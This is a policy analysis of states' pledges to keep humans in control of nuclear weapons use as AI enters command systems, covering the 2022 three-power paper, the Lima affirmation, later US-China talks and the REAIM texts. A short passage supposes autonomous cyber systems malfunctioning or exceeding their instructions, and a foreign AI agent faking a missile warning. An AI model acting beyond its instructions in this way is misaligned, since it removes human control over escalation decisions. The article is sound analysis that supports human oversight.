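# AI and nuclear command: the human-control commitments made alongside the P5 Process

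## The P5 Process and the first pledges of human control

Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have declared that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), must control the use of nuclear weapons. These declarations are public political commitments between governments and have no legal force. Some cover only a leader's decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover the information the leader relies on beforehand and the orders that go out afterwards. The earliest joint pledge, which the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

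Those three, together with Russia and China, are the only countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Diplomats call the five "the P5", after their permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The treaty has been in force since 1970. Its other parties have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and every party must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties normally meet every five years at a Review Conference to examine how the treaty is working.

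### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits the order. Governments keep much of the detail secret, and procedures differ from one country to another, but the response to a missile attack goes roughly like this:

1. Sensing. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines, and radars track whatever is in flight. AI could pick faint signals out of the noise.
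2. Warning. Watch officers judge whether the signals mean an attack and, if so, alert the leadership. AI could help tell a missile from a satellite launch or a faulty sensor.
3. Assessment. Officers work out who fired, how many weapons are coming and what they will hit. AI could merge this with other intelligence, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft response options.
4. Decision. The leader, with whatever advice there is time for, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and how. AI could recommend an option or, in the extreme case, choose one.
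5. Transmission. The command system authenticates the order and carries it to the forces. AI could route messages around damaged networks and watch for intruders.
6. Launch. Crews in silos, submarines and aircraft check the order and carry it out. AI could adjust the targeting or take over the crew's part.

Most of the plausible uses come before the decision. Specialists use the term decision support for software that gathers, filters or interprets information for a human who then decides. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says AI offers better strategic warning, better targeting and faster decisions, but also brings new vulnerabilities and a higher risk of inadvertent escalation. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, described how that might happen in Arms Control Today's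 *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Faster warfare leaves less time for judgment, and a commander under pressure may receive a machine-generated list of options that omits the more inventive ones. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In each of these cases a human still decides, but relies on an account of events largely produced by software.

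Sources disagree about how far this has gone. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to bring AI into nuclear command. But Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some effort goes into AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Their account is more specific than Kimball's, but it is not wholly reassuring, since an intelligence tool that the military adopts for conventional war may well inform a nuclear decision too. Other uses seem fairly low-risk, such as planning and predictive maintenance, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives as examples of where AI could make nuclear forces more efficient.

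### The P5 Process

The P5 Process, the five's irregular talks on nuclear doctrine, risk reduction and treaty duties, would be the natural place for them to agree on limits. Britain established it in 2009, according to the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025). Other accounts, including the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), date it from 2010, when a successful Review Conference gave it momentum. It was meant to help the five advance their treaty obligations by consulting one another on nuclear policy.

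The P5 Process brings together officials, sometimes at the level of deputy minister and sometimes technical experts, but never heads of state, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Britain held the rotating chair in March 2026, when British Pugwash (2026), a group of scientists and others concerned with disarmament, recorded a parliamentary discussion that listed human control over nuclear operations among the causes Britain could support. France took over that summer. The five states adopted a standard format for national reports in 2013 and wrote a joint working paper, *Strategic risk reduction*, for the 2022 Review Conference. The talks have produced no binding limits. Britain founded the process, but its government describes the talks as neither a substitute for high-level bilateral talks nor a format for negotiating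 binding measures.

There were doubts about the forum before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), which drew on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, examined how to reinvigorate it. In the British government's view, the invasion limited progress further, although the five kept meeting. None of them has publicly described the outcome of their latest round, in New York in October 2026.

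The best-known joint text of the five came just before that invasion, on 3 January 2022, when their leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made famous in 1985. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, noted that the five had never before affirmed the principle together. The text, which China Daily's *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022) reproduces, does not mention AI or keeping humans in control. In the closest passage, each of the five states that it intends to strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. That goal is compatible with human control, but a government could also pursue it by automating more.

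### Three of the five make a pledge

A pledge on human control had already been proposed in 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain was the first of the three to make such a commitment. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, 2026), the government committed to maintaining "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and urged other nuclear-weapon states to do the same.

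The joint pledge followed within weeks, in a three-page working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). The three governments submitted it to the Review Conference that opened in New York on 1 August 2022, two years late because of the pandemic. Among other measures to reduce nuclear risk, they undertook to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action that is critical either to informing a government's decision on nuclear use or to carrying it out. They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were writing down an existing practice rather than giving anything up. They also offered the list of measures as a source of elements that the whole conference might endorse, but the conference ended without an agreed final document after Russia objected to the draft.

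The paper does not mention AI, so its promise to keep humans involved applies to any form of automation, old or new, and nobody can avoid it by arguing over what counts as AI. But the three governments also did not indicate which uses of AI they would accept and which they would rule out.

Only three of the five states signed the paper. No Russian diplomat could have signed it, because the first paragraph condemns Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and calls on Moscow to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". The three presented their practices as a way of carrying out the January statement, and also told Russia to recommit to it.

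China's absence is harder to explain. The three governments gave no reason for it, so the explanations here are inferences. The sentence on human control was part of a package that also included openness about nuclear budgets and modernisation plans and a call for moratoriums on producing fissile material for weapons. China publishes far less about its arsenal than the three do and has declared no such moratorium. It was also expanding its arsenal. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) put its likely goal at 1,000 or more deliverable warheads by 2030 and reported little progress in strategic dialogue with Beijing. China therefore had reasons to stay away from the package regardless of its view on human control. Its leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed a narrower version of the principle with President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, which suggests that the principle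 itself was not the main obstacle. Another possible explanation is that the three, as NATO allies that already work closely together on nuclear matters, could easily agree on a joint text.

The US government repeated the pledge as national policy that October in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out the administration's nuclear strategy. In it, the Department of Defense committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases, for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on whether "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The review uses "in the loop" instead of the joint paper's "control and involvement", and it adds the decision to stop using nuclear weapons.

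The sentence closes a paragraph on accidental and mistaken launch, which suggests that the drafters had those risks in mind. Earlier, the paragraph describes the layers of control over missiles on day-to-day alert, the redundant sensors that detect and characterise an attack, and procedures meant to give the President time to gather information. The department expected time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. It kept the capability to launch while an attack is under way, but said that the United States does not rely on doing so. A state that depends less on firing within minutes has less reason to hand warning and assessment to AI.

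### Two kinds of wording

The 2022 texts use what can be called inform-and-execute wording, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and the actions critical to informing that decision and carrying it out. The Lima affirmation uses decision-only wording, since Biden and Xi spoke of human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes the Lima affirmation as an echo of the three-power paper. The two are similar in spirit, but their wording has different consequences along the chain of command.

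Suppose that warning software detects a launch and sends an alert straight to a president's screen, with no analyst in between. Decision-only wording allows this because the president still decides, but inform-and-execute wording prohibits it if the alert counts as critical. Inform-and-execute wording is also the only one of the two that prohibits an automated system from firing the missiles without a crew after the president gives the order. A leader might also give a standing order in peacetime for a machine to retaliate if the capital is destroyed. This is arguably a human decision, so decision-only wording could allow it. A duty to keep humans involved in execution would close most of that loophole.

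The wider formula still does not ban decision support. If an analyst looks at a software alert for ten seconds and passes it on, a human has been involved and the pledge is kept, even if the look added little. The three governments did not define "critical", "informing" or "involvement". The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise each target, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a satellite feed or an intelligence summary. SIPRI found in October 2025 that states still lacked a shared understanding of human control and related terms. Its earlier paper, *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), had called for talks on the precise degree of human control and for clear red lines. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that AI decision support opens new paths to escalation and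 that none of the main initiatives deals with them adequately.

The pledge in Britain's own June 2022 strategy doesn't fit neatly into either type. It names AI, which the joint paper does not, but "human political control" probably commits Britain to less than it seems to. In its 2025 draft report, the UK government explained that only the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use and that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". If political control means the Prime Minister's authority, the strategy by itself is close to a decision-only pledge, and Britain's broader commitment comes from the joint paper.

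### Where the pledges stand in 2026

None of the three governments has withdrawn its pledge. France's position is the clearest. France's national report on actions 5, 20 and 21 (2025) reserves the decision on nuclear use to the President alone. According to the Arms Control Association, France's report for the 2026 Review Conference cites the August 2022 commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. France also told the conference that it attaches the greatest importance to the January 2022 statement of the five. For Britain, the association's fact sheet, last reviewed in July 2026, still lists the AI strategy and the joint paper as commitments in force. It also lists a text that Britain endorsed at a 2024 summit on military AI, which repeats the joint paper's language.

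The United States has kept its pledge under a new president, with slightly different wording. In its national report of May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use, but it dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". A generous reader could see the new version as broader, since it is no longer limited to critical actions. It could also be read as weaker, requiring only one human somewhere in the process of informing the President, whereas the 2022 text required one for every critical action. The administration has not said which it means, and the change may be only editorial.

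Congress has also put human control into statute, where a new posture review cannot remove it. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence law, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the existing principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use must take "positive human actions". But the provision uses the word "should", and it covers the execution of a decision, not the information behind it, where most of the likely uses of AI lie.

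The 2022 review is losing its authority. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that a new Nuclear Strategy Review was guiding changes to the Pentagon's instructions for nuclear use that give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. The May 2026 report to the NPT conference is therefore a better guide to current American policy on human control than the better-known sentence from 2022.

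## The Biden-Xi affirmation in Lima and the US-China talks since

China signed none of the 2022 texts. It accepted the principle of human control two years later in direct talks with the United States, but in narrower terms.

Those talks ran on two tracks, both begun in November 2023. On one, American and Chinese officials met in Washington that month to discuss arms control for the first time in years. They made little progress, and in July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it would hold off on another round, blaming US arms sales to Taiwan.

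The other track concerned AI. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai traces it to Biden and Xi's summit near San Francisco, also in November 2023, where the two agreed to open a government dialogue. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, covered the risks of AI and its global governance. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese Foreign Ministry chose its department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with Washington, to lead its side rather than its arms control department.

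Experts outside government in the two countries had been talking for longer. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019 (Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). It is a "track two" dialogue, meaning that the participants do not negotiate for their governments. A lack of shared definitions hindered the group early on, so it wrote a glossary, which was published in August 2024. Brookings (2025) lists human control of nuclear launch decisions among the aims the two teams found they shared, and notes that the presidents then endorsed it.

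### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit and two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed that it was necessary to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and they also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

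Both sentences appear in the readout's paragraph on AI, which opens by crediting the two governments' AI dialogue. The placement may have mattered to Beijing because it let Xi say something about nuclear weapons without reopening the arms control talks that China had broken off four months earlier. This is an inference, as the readout contains no reasons for the placement.

China had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

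Later accounts have often overstated the sentence. According to a photo caption in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the two presidents agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the readout does not mention execution. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, gives a paraphrase close to the original: they agreed that AI should never receive the authority to initiate a launch.

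### A false warning

The narrow wording leaves out cases like this hypothetical one. A country uses AI software to combine data from its warning satellites and radars. When a spent rocket stage breaks up on re-entry, the software misidentifies the fragments as thirty incoming missiles and reports an attack with 97% confidence. The officer on duty has seen the software get hundreds of events right and passes the report up. The head of state, who has perhaps ten minutes to decide, asks whether the system is reliable, is told that it is, and orders a launch.

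The Lima wording is fully satisfied, because a human held the authority, considered the matter and gave the order, and no machine made any decision. The Arms Control Association's article warns of this kind of failure. It calls the consensus on launch decisions encouraging but says it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

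Whether the wording of the 2022 three-power paper would have done better depends on what the officer who passed the report on was able to do. The paper covers actions critical to informing the decision, and a report of thirty missiles is surely one of those, but a human, the officer, was involved in that action too. In its earlier work on strategic stability, the Arms Control Association cites a description of the human "in the loop" in nuclear command, who has historically had to "verify and analyze the information" from the command systems and deal with technical problems, as well as make the launch decision. By that standard, a state breaks the pledge if it shows its officers only the software's assessment. If the officer could call up the raw radar returns and had the authority to hold the report back, the state has kept the pledge, but the launch could still have happened because this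 officer trusted the software and did not check the returns.

The wider wording also does not require the human check to be independent. If the satellite and radar data both pass through the same software before anyone sees them, a second check may contain the same error as the first.

The readout doesn't support interpreting the Lima affirmation to cover warning software. A defender of that interpretation could make the appealing argument that "control" ought to mean more than giving the order, since a leader acting on false information is not in control in any useful sense. But leaders have always had to rely on reports that might be wrong, and few people would say that a decision based on a faulty radar was not under human control.

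The same example can also support using AI, since better software might have recognised the debris that a tired officer took for missiles. Tsinghua University's CISS, which convenes the dialogue with Brookings, has published the view that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that both sides should also consider its benefits. It suggests looking for red lines that both could accept. The Lima affirmation set one such line at the last step in the chain, the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government is likely to want to hand to AI.

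### Objections to the affirmation, and some replies

One complaint is that the Lima affirmation, like the 2022 paper, left its terms undefined. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) records participants observing that four of the five nuclear-weapon states had by then made political statements of this kind, but that there was no agreed understanding of what they meant in practice. The participants also knew of no process or metrics for judging a proposal to put more AI into nuclear command. SIPRI (2026) surveys China, India and the United States and tries to work out where each state may be applying the phrases "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control".

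The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary partly answers this complaint, since some shared vocabulary existed by the time of Lima, even if no government had adopted it. The affirmation is also short enough that its core meaning is fairly clear, which is that a machine may not decide to use nuclear weapons. It is harder to tell how the affirmation applies to uses of AI that stop short of that decision.

Verification is a more serious difficulty. In an interview presented in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Chestnut Greitens asked Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, whether a promise to keep humans in the loop is a credible assurance or only a temporary and tactical one, given how hard it is to verify any use of AI in nuclear command. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether the report on a general's screen came from an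 analyst or a model. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both the US and Chinese governments as opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems, and SIPRI had to supplement official sources with technical, media and industry reports.

This particular promise arguably needs little enforcement. A head of state who gave launch authority to a computer would be giving away the greatest power of the office, and leaders don't usually do that, least of all in a system as centralised as China's. This is a good argument about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it supports the remaining objection, that the affirmation required no concession from either side. The United States had already promised more in 2022, and nothing in the readout suggests that either government had to change its plans.

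China, by contrast, had no earlier pledge to repeat. The length of the negotiation also suggests that Beijing saw agreeing to the sentence as a concession. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that Xi agreed only after "a year of grinding diplomacy". China may have delayed because it disliked the precedent of discussing its nuclear forces with a much larger nuclear power, or because it was holding the sentence back as something to trade.

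The two governments did almost nothing to build on the Lima affirmation in the year and a half that followed, although the best argument for it at the time was that it gave them a basis for further work. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area of cooperation, but according to CNAS the two did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that the two countries had found important common ground in Lima, but that both also seemed to be building more AI into their nuclear forces and the systems around them.

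### The talks resume under Trump

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Nuclear weapons do not seem to have been the main concern. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the leading American voice on the subject, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", the Malay Mail (2026) reported. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua expected a broader agenda than in 2024, which could include topics such as AI's effect on youth employment.

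The experts' group tried to bring the military questions back. In early September 2026, ahead of Xi's return visit to Washington, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published two proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes the proposals.

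Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country attacked might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental.

Jiang supports the principle affirmed in Lima and wants both governments to explicitly rule out AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" is a fair criticism of Lima, because without one the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

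The ban on autonomous attacks addresses a danger that neither the Lima wording nor the three-power wording covers. Both concern what a state does with AI inside its own command system. In the false-warning example, a foreign AI agent that had got into the radar network could have produced the same warning of thirty missiles, perhaps without anyone having told it to. The country could then keep every promise about human control and still launch on bad information.

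Jiang's remaining idea is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might read the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Calls on a crisis line might go unanswered. In the Reuters story, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls over the existing military crisis line during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The incidents that worry Sisson and Jiang could leave a government only minutes to respond. A line that works only after the leadership has decided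 would be of some use in keeping a slow crisis from getting worse, but of very little use during a false warning.

Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. Within weeks they agreed to something resembling the hotline, although there is no evidence that the experts' paper was the cause. Just before Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, American officials meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI-related national security incidents, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The American fact sheet issued after the summit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that "super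 intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China confirmed the AI channel in its own statement, and that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. These appear to be separate arrangements. If so, different offices may end up handling the military line that Jiang asked for and the AI line that the presidents agreed on.

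Lonergan advises judging the package as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The package has no enforcement or verification, and it does not limit what either country may build. Lonergan's standard seems right, and by it the channel is a real addition to Lima, which contained no procedure.

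The September talks added less on human control itself. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees this as an echo of Lima, but the similarity is weak because the remark is about AI in general and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese text also attributes the remark to Xi alone, whereas the Lima readout attributes its sentence to both leaders.

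### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Pacific economic summit, and that day also held three-way talks with Vladimir Putin that touched on nuclear arms (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI, which he called very important. He said both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

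The Chinese account does not record this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Neither military operations nor nuclear weapons come up. The account again presents the remark as Xi's view of what the countries should do, although it uses the word "agreed" for a plan of action on the wider relationship.

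The agreement Bessent described fits what China already says in public. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a spokesperson for China's Ministry of National Defense, asked about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies, insisted that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control. Xi could easily have said something similar to Trump in private, and Bessent could have heard it as a deal. But Bessent's account on television, which China's published version does not match, is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima readout was.

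If the agreement is as Bessent describes it, it is broader than the Lima affirmation because it covers every major military action. That would certainly include a nuclear strike, although his quoted remarks never name nuclear weapons. But it is also looser, because it only requires a human to be "involved", while the Lima affirmation calls for human control. The leader in the false-warning example was involved, and would have complied with either agreement. At one point Bessent speaks of humans taking part in "any military decisions that SI makes", which, read literally, would mean that the machine decides. That remark was off the cuff and shouldn't be given too much weight, but a written text would have settled the point, along with what counts as "major".

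More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the known agenda items are tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

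## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Lima affirmation covered only two governments. Well before it, the United States had tried to persuade other countries, including the many without nuclear weapons, to accept the wider wording of 2022. It first tried in The Hague in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the State Department presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

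### The clause that disappeared

The February version had twelve non-binding guidelines, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. One guideline applied the inform-and-execute wording of the 2022 three-power paper to every state, but changed "will maintain" to "should maintain". The Washington Examiner featured this clause in its headline, *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

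By November the clause was gone. The revised text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), contains ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons.

The fullest explanation for the missing clause comes from an analyst rather than the US government. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) writes that many signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants nuclear weapons abolished may well hesitate to endorse a sentence about their proper use, because it assumes that some states will keep them. Depp doesn't name the reluctant states. Two Pentagon officials, Steene and Jenks (2023), went through the new version paragraph by paragraph in November 2023 in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.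 They didn't mention the missing clause, although Steene had helped to develop the declaration.

Washington had good reason to give way. The American Society of International Law's *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) recorded that the United States had not announced any endorsers eight months after the launch. If Depp is right, dropping the clause was one of the concessions Washington made to get other governments to sign.

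The November revision also weakened the language on human control outside the nuclear clause. In February, military personnel were to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", and in November only "appropriate care", although the measure on training still mentions judgment. Depp considers the changes outside the nuclear clause to be improvements or very minor, and some were improvements, such as a new reference to automation bias. The commitment to continued discussions moved to a list of pledges at the end, though Depp writes that the new version abandoned it. The revision did remove a request to discuss exports of military AI.

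### What the declaration still covers

Under the ten remaining measures, states should:

- have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles;
- take steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of military AI lawful;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications;
- minimise unintended bias;
- see that personnel take appropriate care;
- make methods, data sources and documentation open to audit by their own defence staff;
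- train users to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias;
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
- test systems rigorously throughout their lives;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

None of these measures exempts nuclear forces. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision support and software that combines intelligence and surveillance data, which fairly describes the warning software in the false-warning example. A state that took the measures seriously would have tested that software against debris from a rocket stage and trained the officer on duty not to defer to it. The revised declaration therefore addresses the danger of a false warning better than the Lima affirmation does, even though it never mentions nuclear weapons.

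It does so only weakly, however. The measures often use words like "appropriate", which each government interprets for itself. They also don't require a human at any particular step between sensor and launch. Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration adds no legal obligations. Its endorsers undertake to release "appropriate information" on how they are implementing it, but there are no inspections or penalties.

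After the clause was removed, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023. Less than two weeks later the total was 45, including Britain and France, with China "notably absent", as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. According to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 54 states had joined by March 2024, and they planned three working groups at a meeting hosted by the State Department. DefenseScoop (2024) put the number at close to 60 that October.

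It is unclear whether the declaration is still active under the Trump administration. There seems to be no public record of the administration withdrawing from it, convening the endorsers or announcing new ones. The endorsements presumably still stand, but the regular dialogue, which was the declaration's main practical result, may well have lapsed.

### The Hague, 2023

Two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, organised the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands hosted on 15 and 16 February 2023. Unlike the Political Declaration, which is for governments, the summits also bring in companies, researchers and campaigners.

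The outcome text, the Call to Action of REAIM (2023), has 25 points and no nuclear language. In the passages closest to the subject, the endorsers pledge to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using military AI, and they stress human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The second phrase could describe a head of state with ten minutes to decide, but the text does not apply it to nuclear weapons or any other specific case. The Call to Action also warns that adopting AI too slowly may put a military at a disadvantage.

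The Dutch foreign minister told the closing session that more than 60 countries had endorsed the text (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). The American Society of International Law later counted 57 governments, and its figure is probably more accurate because the society had months to check. The endorsers included the United States, China, Britain and France. The organisers had not invited Russia.

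### Seoul, 2024

South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain co-hosted it, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) records that more than 90 states sent representatives to the ministerial meeting and that 61 supported the outcome text.

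The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) restored the nuclear clause. Its fifth paragraph calls it "especially crucial" that humans keep control of, and stay involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions on nuclear use. It adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

The rider is good evidence for Depp's account of 2023. It reassures the kind of government that Depp describes, one that fears giving approval to nuclear weapons. With the rider in place, about 60 states accepted a sentence that the United States had cut ten months earlier to attract endorsers.

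But the wording on human control had also become weaker by the time of the Seoul summit. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to maintain human control, and the State Department turned that promise into a recommendation in February 2023. The Seoul endorsers only stress that maintaining human control is crucial, which a country without nuclear weapons can easily do because it is expressing an opinion about other countries' arsenals. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) overstates the Blueprint by describing it as an agreement "promising to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control". The three powers made that promise in their 2022 paper, and the Blueprint repeated the paper's language without adding to it.

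### A Coruña, 2026

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that Spain ran five regional consultations beforehand with South Korea and the Netherlands, in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan.

REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) is the most practical of the three texts, with recommendations on audit trails, incident reporting and training before a system enters service. Its statement that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" is the clearest on the subject in any REAIM document. It lists fatigue among the factors that should determine how much human involvement is appropriate, and suggests that states consider crisis-communication arrangements. Although the text has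 no nuclear language, a government could apply all of this guidance to a warning centre.

Support was lower. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the text by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. The official list, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 states. It includes Britain and France but not the United States, China or Russia.

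RSIS does not find the nuclear omission surprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This convincingly explains why one proposal failed. A commission of experts set up through REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, and no nuclear-armed state was likely to accept that at a two-day summit. The RSIS explanation is less convincing for the Seoul sentence, which was also dropped, because Britain and France had been committed to that wording since 2022 and would have lost nothing by repeating it. Perhaps another participant objected, or perhaps the drafters thought it enough that the new text builds on the Blueprint and aims to put its principles into practice. In the second case, the Seoul sentence still has some standing, though someone who read only the A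 Coruña text would not know about it.

### Who endorsed what

Only the Seoul Blueprint, among these four texts, has a nuclear clause.

| | Call to Action, The Hague (February 2023) | Political Declaration, revised (November 2023) | Blueprint for Action, Seoul (September 2024) | Pathways to Action, A Coruña (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear clause | No | No | Yes | No |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed (drafted it) | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
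| Britain | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| France | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
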